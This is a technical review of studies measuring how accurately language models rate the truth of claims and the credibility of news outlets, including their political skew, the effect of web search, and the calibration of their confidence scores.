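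The team averaged the ten ratings for each claim, giving more weight to workers who agreed with others, and compared the result with PolitiFact's verdict. The averages matched the verdict for 80% of claims when the verdicts had two levels, 60% with three and 32% with all six. Random guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%. Workers in an earlier study, who rated the same claims on PolitiFact's six levels, reached 83%, 60% and 37%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Letting workers choose their own numbers therefore doesn't seem to make a crowd more accurate.

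Individual workers agreed very little with one another, so a single lay rating is a poor ground truth. Krippendorff's α, which resembles κ but works for many raters, was 0.15 among workers who chose their own numbers and 0.29 among those who used a six-level scale. Averages of ten ratings did much better, with an α of 0.63 against PolitiFact's verdicts, which makes them a decent ground truth.

Crowd workers saw little difference between Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, or between Mostly True and True, but they saw Half True as distinct from both groups. If a developer wants a score that matches how true claims seem to the public, six equally spaced levels are probably the wrong target. The developer can test such a score against crowd ratings, but those ratings can't show whether the public is right. Soprano and colleagues used PolitiFact's verdicts to judge that.

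### Ratings of whole outlets

Ratings of outlets, such as NewsGuard's, are attractive because they cover millions of articles at once. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site, grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher numbers are worse, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) explains.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings, including these two, after converting them all to a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts broadly agree on which outlets are better.

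Services that rate news outlets can give the same outlet very different scores. The website Before It's News got 0 from NewsGuard and 0.42 from Media Bias/Fact Check. Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. A threshold of 0.60 put 80% of the outlets rated by those fact-checkers in the low-quality group, but only 29% of those rated by another service, Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two rated different outlets. A system that learns to copy one set of ratings could still score badly against another.

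Outlet ratings can validate a score for outlets, or an average over many articles, but not a score for a single article.

### What TRACE's results show

Each TRACE label is the outlet's rating multiplied by an estimate of the "information saved" after the text was deliberately damaged. Chandra and colleagues calculated the outlet's rating by weighting Media Bias/Fact Check at 40%, Ad Fontes Media at 35% and NewsGuard at 25%. Three older language models estimated the information saved by comparing 500 pairs of texts for each type of damage. The label therefore combines the outlet's reputation with the models' estimates, and no one checked the article's claims.

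For an article from an outlet rated 0.9, the labels are:

| What the program did to the article | Information saved | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.90 |
| Repeated some words | 95% | 0.86 |
| Added stray punctuation | 92% | 0.83 |
| Misspelled common words | 85% | 0.77 |
| Inserted nonsense words | 70% | 0.63 |
| Cut words to their stems | 62% | 0.56 |
| Shuffled words within passages | 55% | 0.50 |
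| Changed or deleted numbers | 50% | 0.45 |
| Replaced words with their opposites | 40% | 0.36 |

Cutting words to their stems, so that "jumping" becomes "jump", makes a text ugly but leaves its claims essentially the same. Doubling the death toll in a report makes it false, yet the labels for these two changes differ by only 0.11. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that recoverable information is not the same as reliability. They argue that quality falls as information disappears, and that bad writing tends to accompany unreliable content on the web. This may be true on average, but it also means a model can do well on these labels by detecting bad writing.

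On more than 1,100 test texts, TRACE's scores were off by 0.09 on average and had an R² of 0.78. This statistic compares the model with a program that always guesses the average label:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors / sum of that program's squared errors)

An R² of 0.78 means that the model's squared errors added up to 22% of those of a program that always guesses the average label. None of the test texts came from outlets in the training data, so the model didn't simply memorise outlets. It can predict this kind of label for texts from new outlets, but that doesn't show that it can recognise false claims. If every article came from an outlet rated 0.9, a program that recognised only the type of damage would get an R² of 1 without checking any facts. Real outlets' ratings vary, but most of the labels were between 0.8 and 1.0 before the damage, so the damage probably explains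 much of the variation in the final labels.

One of the team's own experiments supports this. When they left out the two types of damage that change facts, altered numbers and opposites, R² fell only to 0.72. However, a scorer that used simple features such as readability and emotional tone never got above 0.04, so the task isn't trivial, although those features weren't designed to detect shuffled or truncated words.

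Chandra and colleagues also tested TRACE on four outside datasets, counting scores of at least 0.5 as "reliable". It was right for 82% of claims from Snopes, 78% from PolitiFact, 75% from FEVER and 71% from LIAR. The labels in these datasets don't depend on outlet ratings or artificial damage, so these results are better evidence about facts than the R². The paper doesn't give the mix of true and false claims. If its PolitiFact claims had the same mix as those in LIAR-New, always answering "unreliable" would beat TRACE by 7 percentage points.

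The LIAR result looks stronger, because always giving the more common answer would be right for only 56% of the test set that Pelrine and colleagues used. If TRACE was tested on the same split, a model with about a billion parameters and no web search scored slightly higher than GPT-4's 68.2%. That is surprising. Part of the explanation could be that the training data included the verdicts, since all four datasets are older than the IBM model behind TRACE. On FEVER, the best competing system was the rule-based scorer, which can't check facts but got 72%, only 3 points less than TRACE.

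## How often do the scores agree with fact-checkers and other experts?

### True or false

In 2023, GPT-4 was slightly better than the published methods at separating statements PolitiFact had rated true from those it had rated false. The best published accuracy on the LIAR test set was 62%. Pelrine and colleagues got 64.9% from GPT-4 with a score threshold of 50, and 68.2% with a tuned threshold of 71.

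Moving the threshold changes the verdict only for statements that scored between 50 and 71. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points across 1,267 statements, which means that about 42 more statements in this range were false than true by PolitiFact's standard, although their scores would normally be read as "probably true". GPT-4's scores stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from interpreting them differently. Developers therefore have to compare scores with labels to decide where to separate true from false.

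Accuracy also depends on whether it includes the claims a model declines to judge. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims in several languages and let them give no verdict. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Because accuracy was measured only on the claims a model judged, GPT-4o gave a correct verdict on about 42% of the full set. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was 69% accurate but gave no verdict on only 17%, so it was correct on about 58% of the full set. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

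### Graded verdicts

Matching a fact-checker's exact rating is much harder. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not Enough Information". The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score for a rating is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct) and recall (the share of claims with that rating that the model identified).

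Without web search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six ratings were equally common. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better, though one did slightly worse than its standard counterpart.

Macro F1 treats a near miss and a complete reversal as equally wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues used measures that reflect how far off each answer is when they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on their 150 statements with five grades. When the model saw only the statement, its mean squared error was 2.3, no better than the 2.2 that a program would get on the full set by always answering "Half True". The team then used a system that splits each statement into claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and has the model combine the results. The error fell to 1.3, and weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more heavily,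 rose from 0.43 to 0.68.

These results exclude the statements that Gemini called unverifiable, which numbered 61 of the 150 without search and 49 with it. When those answers counted as misses, search raised the average hit rate across the grades only from 21% to 25%. Search brought the verdicts closer to the fact-checkers' but seldom made them identical.

The study's best κ for Gemini, 0.81, comes from running the system three times and keeping whichever answer was closest to the fact-checkers' verdict. Users can't do this, because they don't know the right verdict.

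Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so their absolute scores probably understate what current systems can do.

### What web search adds

Web search can help a model by finding evidence about the claim or by finding a page where a fact-checker has already given the verdict. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by 0.35 for its smaller version. But 46% of GPT-4o's answers and 44% of the smaller model's linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

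DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database. With this help, GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that models are limited by access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six results for 98% of the claims, so a model could do very well by copying the verdict.

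Chowdhury and colleagues blocked PolitiFact's pages, so the smaller improvement they found is better evidence about new claims. However, other websites may repeat PolitiFact's findings. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter, goes further by excluding all evidence published after the claim.

Giving a model bad evidence can be worse than giving it none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on samples from two datasets, using the same prompt and changing only the evidence. One source of evidence was a simple retrieval method that looked for documents sharing distinctive words with the claim. Another was the reference evidence supplied with the dataset.

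| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81% | 69% |
| The claim and evidence from simple retrieval | 38% | 60% |
| The claim and the reference evidence | 87% | 71% |

On AVeriTeC, the model got 51 claims right on its own and 24 with the retrieved evidence. With the reference evidence it got 55, but a gain of four claims could easily be chance. The 81% may also be partly due to memory, since AVeriTeC was public well before this model came out. But memory can't explain why the model did so much worse with poor evidence. A developer who adds a search tool to a strong model should check that it doesn't make the verdicts worse.

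Models also sometimes make the opposite mistake and don't use good evidence that is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this in models with web search, including how often they answer from the search results without opening any pages.

### Ratings of news outlets

Several teams have asked models to rate whole outlets instead of claims. To compare the ratings, most use Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

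| Outlets | Models | Agreement with the human ratings | Political skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,523 news sites | 9 | Average ρ of 0.50 | Seven models favoured left-leaning US sites |
| 2,286 English-language sites | 6 | 85–97% of unreliable sites identified, but up to 35% of reliable ones misjudged | Reliable right-leaning sites misjudged most often |
| 27 US outlets | 3 | ρ of 0.80–0.84 | Ratings closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' |
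| 20 German outlets | 3 | ρ of 0.86–0.93 | No consistent direction |
| 20 Bangladeshi outlets | 9 | Average ρ of 0.45 | Six models favoured outlets they linked to the Awami League |

The largest audit is *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which Yang and Menczer published in 2023 and updated in 2025 with newer models. They gave each model only a site's web address and asked for a rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another (average ρ of 0.79) than with those of human experts (0.50). Yang and Menczer suspect this is because the models were trained on much of the same text. If so, a second model that gives an outlet the same score adds little independent confirmation.

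*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the text of websites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models caught most of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also rejected about a third of those it considers reliable. Part of the reason may be that NewsGuard considers things like ownership and corrections policies, which a homepage may not show. The models also did well at the extremes of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but disagreed about outlets of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of those unreliable.

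*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports the highest correlations. It compared three open models with Media Bias/Fact Check on 47 outlets. Public opinion surveys had covered these outlets, so they were probably better known than most sites in the larger audit. The models may also have seen the expert ratings in training. One model named Media Bias/Fact Check or another rating service in 1.8% of its explanations.

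*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) reports the weakest of these tests. The human ratings came from 32 mostly young people in journalism and media studies rather than from a rating organisation. With only 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is barely distinguishable from chance.

### Political skew

An AI system can give one side's outlets lower scores on average without being biased, since those outlets may be less reliable. Yang and Menczer therefore subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 outlets with known political audiences, and compared the differences. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning outlets relative to right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant skew. Telling a model to identify as a Republican shifted its ratings in favour of right-leaning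 outlets, and telling it to identify as an Independent brought them closest to the experts'.

Loru and colleagues found a skew in the same direction. They repeatedly sampled equal numbers of sites from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

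Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow the experts. In their US data, expert ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and at −0.47 with Republicans' trust, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. This can't explain the skew in the two larger audits, because they measured how models departed from expert ratings. It also doesn't fit their own results very well, since expert ratings correlated most strongly with political independents' trust, at 0.77, while the models' ratings had almost no correlation with it. A simpler summary is that models roughly follow expert ratings and, at least in the United States, often make errors that favour the left.

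Prama and Islam report that models scored Bangladeshi outlets linked to the Awami League, one of the country's two main parties, about 1.5 times as high as those linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. This result is harder to interpret because the models also decided which outlets were linked to which party, and the human raters considered 19 of the 20 outlets independent. A model may be wrong about an outlet's politics, its credibility or both, and this comparison can't distinguish between these errors.

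### Does agreement require evaluation?

Loru and colleagues argue that models can agree with experts without evaluating anything. They say models rely on associations between words and on patterns from training, whereas experts apply standards. The first of their two kinds of evidence is the keywords that the models gave to justify their ratings. Words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" often accompanied a verdict of "unreliable", while "local news" accompanied "reliable". But the models wrote these keywords when asked for reasons, so the keywords don't establish what produced the ratings.

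When the models received only a site's address, they did almost as well as with its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash got an F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.86, and GPT-4o mini got 0.77 instead of 0.79. The models had clearly learned something about these outlets in training, and their ratings seem to depend more on an outlet's reputation than on the words on its page. An editor can likewise call Reuters reliable without rereading it.

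A score may be useful whatever produces it, and the study's own experiment with people gives this view some support. Fifty Italian speakers and a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Italian news sites by the same procedure. They chose five criteria from a list of six, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, then gave a verdict. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. Gemini caught all the unreliable sites, but it also rejected about 80% of the sites that the participants considered reliable. Following a careful procedure doesn't guarantee a good judgement, and remembering a site's reputation may be a better guide than browsing it for a few minutes.

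But this reply depends on the model having a reputation to remember, and on that reputation still being deserved.

**Unfamiliar outlets.** In Yang and Menczer's audit, models rated fewer of the less popular outlets, and larger models were more likely to report that a site was unfamiliar. Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Some models rated sites that they had misidentified or failed to identify. For example, five of the nine confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among the sites that models did rate, agreement with experts wasn't clearly lower for less popular ones, so a model that declines to rate unfamiliar outlets may still be useful for the rest.

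**Changed outlets.** Suppose a respected newspaper gets a new owner and starts printing badly sourced stories. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They showed models that can read images screenshots of the same article under different news outlets' names, and asked whether this was a credible news source. They measured the answer as the log-odds of "yes" against "no", which converts to a probability like this:

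probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the outlet's name from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer* lowered the log-odds from 6.32 to −4.59, or from a probability of 99.8% to 1%. The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of ρ = 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but with so few outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model clearly erred on the *Daily Mail*, giving it a probability of about 81% despite its low rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

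Liao and Cao then wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same stories. A suspicious version under a respected name still got log-odds of 1.58, or about 83%, and the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. It's reasonable for the name to matter, since the question was about the source. But a model like this would keep giving a newspaper high scores for some time after a new owner had ruined it. A larger model may not help, because the name's influence tended to grow with model size.

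Agreement with older expert ratings is the strongest evidence that a model is right when an outlet is well known and hasn't changed much. But experts have usually rated those outlets already, and anyone can look the ratings up. A model would be most valuable for new, obscure or recently changed outlets, where this agreement is the weakest evidence.

Scores might improve if the model worked through the experts' criteria. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, wrote prompts based on the criteria that professional fact-checkers apply to outlets, then combined the model's answers into a prediction. They report sizable improvements over strong baselines. If an outlet has changed, though, the model would have to answer from the outlet's recent articles rather than from memory.

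### Why a high correlation can hide inflated scores

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. In this invented example, a model rates five outlets that experts have also rated:

| Outlet | Experts' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 64 |
| B | 30 | 72 |
| C | 50 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 88 |
| E | 90 | 96 |

Both raters put the outlets in the same order, so ρ is 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also 1, because the model's score is always 60 plus 0.4 times the experts' score. Yet all the model's scores are too high, by 30 points on average. If a browser extension warned readers about outlets scoring below 60, the experts' scores would trigger three warnings and the model's none.

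The correlations in the outlet audits therefore show how well the scores rank outlets, but not whether a model's 0.8 means the same as an expert's 0.8. Anyone who wants to use the number itself also needs to know the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' or, if the score is a probability, how well calibrated it is.

### Languages, topics and recent events

**Languages.** Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4 on English and German news texts. Choosing among three grades of truth, it was right 71.4% of the time in English and 63.6% in German. The texts differed between the two languages, so language may not be the only cause of the gap. Newer models seem to have narrowed it. *VeriTaS* tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, and only GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 had noticeable trouble with claims in languages other than English. The language of the prompt seems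 to matter little when models rate outlets. Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked each question in English and German and found only one significant effect on accuracy, a small advantage for English in one model.

Scientific claims can be hard for a model to check even when it has the relevant study. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three models on 84 false claims from an existing dataset, each of which misrepresented a real study. When GPT-5 received the full study and a short prompt, it called only 33% of the claims incorrect. A detailed prompt about how to check facts raised this to 75%. Claude Opus 4.7 never got above 45%, although with the detailed prompt its verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, scored highest, at 77%. These results show that changing the prompt can matter more than changing the model. They don't show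 which model is the best fact-checker, because every claim was false and a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

Claims that included video were the hardest for almost all the models in *VeriTaS*. Many of the models also leaned strongly towards the negative rating, "compromised". GPT-4 leaned the other way on LIAR, so developers can't assume that all models err in the same direction.

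**Recent events.** A model without web search can't know what happened after its training data ends, but it may still judge some newer claims correctly. GPT-4 did reasonably well on LIAR-New, which mostly postdated its training data, and Pelrine and colleagues suggest that it used what it knew about older events. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some claims in a newer benchmark, though made after the models' cutoff dates, were about historical events or long-standing policies that the models already knew about. A test with recent claims may therefore overstate how well a model handles recent facts.

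*Retrieved but Not Read* avoids this by using facts that changed after the training cutoff, such as the wording of drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about these facts.

A model's own account of what it knows is an unreliable guide to when it needs to search. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models' knowledge of financial facts from different periods. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but its self-reported knowledge extended to the first quarter of 2023. GPT-5, by contrast, was right more often than it reported knowing the answer.

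## When a model gives a claim 80%, is it true 80% of the time?

A single claim can't answer this question, because a false claim that scored 80% may simply be one of the 20% that an accurate score allows for. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *s* that it gives, the share of true claims among those with that score is also *s*:

P(claim is true | score = s) = s

A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score of 0.60. Anyone who treats that score as a "yes" has a 40% chance of being wrong.

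### An example with 100 claims

Suppose a model scores 100 claims and uses only three different numbers:

| Score | Claims | True claims | Share true | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | None |
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 10 points too low |

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 60% is on the diagonal, the point for 90% is below it and the point for 20% is above it, so the model's scores are too extreme in both directions.

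The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between the score and the share of true claims, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.09

Real models give more than three different scores, so researchers usually group similar ones, for example into ten intervals of equal width. The choice of groups affects the result. If all 100 claims went into one group, the average score would be 60%, the share of true claims would be 57%, and the ECE would be only 0.03, because the errors at the two ends would partly cancel out.

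The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A true claim scored 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, and a false claim with the same score adds 0.9² = 0.81. Over the 100 claims:

Brier score = (30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36 + 9 × 0.64 + 21 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.222

A lower Brier score is better, and giving every claim 50% results in a score of 0.25. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, giving it 70% results in an expected Brier score of 0.21, while giving it 90% results in 0.25. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure for this reason.

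When all the claims in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.035 + 0.245 = 0.222

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's score and its share of true claims, weighted by group size, which here is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.10². Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims (75%, 60% and 30%) and the overall 57%, weighted the same way. Uncertainty is 0.57 × 0.43 and depends only on the claims, so no model can change it.

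Suppose a program gives every claim 57%, and exactly 57% of the claims are true. The program is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0 and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Its Brier score is 0.245, worse than the model's 0.222, because it has no discrimination and so cannot separate true claims from false ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination separately with the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties broken at random (*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, 2025). With true claims as the positive cases, the AUROC is 0.70 for the model in the example and 0.50 for the program that always answers 57%. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored factual statements in several languages. Every method they tested was poor at separating true statements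 from false ones in languages with fewer resources, and they conclude that this undermines the value of good calibration in those languages.

Calibration can also look different if each score is converted into confidence in the more likely verdict, so that 20% becomes 80% confidence in "false". The scores in the example average 60%, only 3 points above the share of true claims, so the model hardly seems biased. But its average confidence is 78%, and 69 of its 100 verdicts are right, so it is overconfident by 9 points.

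### Calibration for half-truths

All these formulas need an outcome of 1 or 0, which PolitiFact's Half True doesn't provide. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the six ratings a claim might get:

| Rating | Probability | Value, if the levels are equally spaced |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 1.0 |
| Mostly True | 15% | 0.8 |
| Half True | 45% | 0.6 |
| Mostly False | 20% | 0.4 |
| False | 8% | 0.2 |
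| Pants on Fire | 2% | 0 |

Developers can cut the scale in two and report the probability that a claim falls in the upper part. The score is 70% if Half True counts as true and 25% if it counts as false. Both scores can be perfectly calibrated because they predict different things, so a user who sees "70% likely to be true" needs to know which cut the developers chose. If the developers move the cut without changing the tool's scores, its calibration changes.

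They can also report the expected rating, which is the average of the values in the last column, weighted by probability, and is 0.59 here. To test it, they would collect claims with an expected rating of about 0.59 and check whether the fact-checkers' ratings of those claims average 0.59. The expected rating uses the whole scale, but it assumes that the levels are equally far apart. Like any average, it also doesn't show the spread, so a claim given a 100% chance of Half True gets the same 0.6 as one given a 60% chance of True and a 40% chance of Pants on Fire.

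The remaining option is to report all six probabilities and check each one. For example, 45% of the claims given a 45% probability of being Half True should have that rating. Only this option distinguishes a known half-truth from an unresolved question, and developers can calculate the other two scores from it. But it requires far more data, because there must be enough examples of even the rare ratings, and six percentages are a lot to show a user.

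Most tools ask the model for one number without specifying any of this. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models rate posts from 0 ("not misleading") to 1 ("extremely misleading"). They checked the ratings on 2,159 claims with PolitiFact verdicts, none of them Half True.

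| PolitiFact verdict | Claims | Average from GPT-5.4 mini | Average from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.656 | 0.369 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.763 | 0.545 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.873 | 0.774 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.918 | 0.895 |

Both models put the four levels in the right order, and the larger one separates them better. The midpoint of 0.5 would be a poor cutoff between true and false, much as the midpoint was for GPT-4, whose best cutoff was 71 out of 100. Chuai and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.86 for the smaller model, which then correctly classified 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones.

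The average of 0.656 for true claims doesn't establish that calibration is poor, because the table groups claims by verdict. Measuring calibration requires grouping them by score and counting how many in each group are true. About 91% of these claims were false or mostly false, and the smaller model's scores average 0.90 over the whole set, so as probabilities that a claim is false, they are almost exactly right on average. If half the claims had been true, the same averages for true and false claims would give an overall average of 0.82, which is 32 points too high.

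### How the mix of claims changes a score's meaning

A score can be well calibrated for one collection of claims and badly calibrated for another. Suppose a model gives 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones a score of 80%. In a collection of 500 true claims and 500 false ones, 200 true claims and 50 false ones get that score. Since 200 of those 250 claims, or 80%, are true, the score is well calibrated for this collection.

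Now suppose only 100 of 1,000 claims are true. If the model scores true and false claims exactly as before, it gives 80% to 40 of the 100 true claims and 90 of the 900 false ones. Only 40 of these 130 claims, or about 31%, are true.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a general correction, which is simplest to express in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and a base rate of 10% (the share of claims that are true) is odds of 1 to 9.

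new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

In the example, the corrected odds are 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%. If 90% of claims were true instead, the correction would raise the 80% score to 97%.

Base rates do vary this much. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful, so few of the claims in their archives are true. For *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gathered 137,393 claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or plainly false, and only 9% were true. They then drew a more balanced test set of 5,000 claims, of which 41% were true. The share can be higher elsewhere. For *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 409 passages from TikTok videos about pregnancy and the period after birth, and about 70% were accurate.

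For a score of 80% that is right when half the claims are true, the correction gives:

| Collection | Share true | What 80% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The 137,393 fact-checked claims | 9% | 28% |
| LIAR-New, with Half True counted as true | 15% | 41% |
| The 5,000 claims in the test set | 41% | 73% |
| The TikTok passages | 70% | 90% |

These figures assume that true claims are as likely as before to score 80%, and that false claims are too. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example where this kind of assumption holds, in which a disease becomes more common but its signs stay the same. It may not hold for factual claims. If the extra false claims are crude hoaxes, fewer of them will score 80%, and claims with that score will be true more often than these figures show. Plausible rumours will have the opposite effect.

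Image classifiers have the same basic problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that their calibration error generally grew as the mix of cases in use moved away from the mix in testing. A fact-checking tool's calibration depends on the mix of true and false claims its users enter, which a benchmark doesn't measure. A claim that scores 80% would pass Veracity's 60% threshold for sharing whether the tool's users mostly enter true claims or mostly hoaxes.

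### Confidence in a model's own answers

In much of the research on calibration, a model answers a question and then gives a probability that its answer is correct. This is a different task from scoring claims.

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote and keep private. Some need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others are about a particular word in a well-known book, or a detail only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time with a probability from 0 to 100. A volunteer with internet access also took the test, with one minute per question.

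A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The last column below adds a stricter comparison, the Brier score each model would have had if it had given the same answers but always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
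|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence between answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored at least as well by giving every answer the same probability, and Flash-Lite would have scored much better that way. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

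The best models tended to be underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated about 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right more often than that. The questions may explain this as much as the models do, since some wrong options may have been easier to rule out than intended.

Stated confidence did much worse in other tests. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) averaged results over 16 models on six benchmarks. On every benchmark, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence was between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ECE was 0.778, meaning that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 78 percentage points.

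Model choice probably explains part of the difference, because Wu and colleagues ran some of the more expensive models, including ones that reason heavily, on only one benchmark. Question difficulty may explain more. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models are overconfident on both.

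### Scores for other people's claims

A model that is well calibrated on its own answers may still be poorly calibrated on claims. It answers a question with whatever it rates most likely, so the share of correct answers depends on its ability. Someone else chooses the claims it scores, perhaps to mislead, so the share of true claims doesn't depend on the model.

The lowest calibration errors come from a small test. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged 95 claims, 57 of them true, and stated its confidence in each verdict. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.022 without web search and 0.010 with it.

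These calibration errors are tiny, but GPT-5.4 got only three claims wrong without search and two with it, so stating 97% or 98% every time would also have been well calibrated. Without search, its Brier score was 0.0310, slightly worse than the 0.0306 it would have scored by always stating 97%. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can be right and confident about fairly easy claims, but not whether claims it gives 60% are true 60% of the time.

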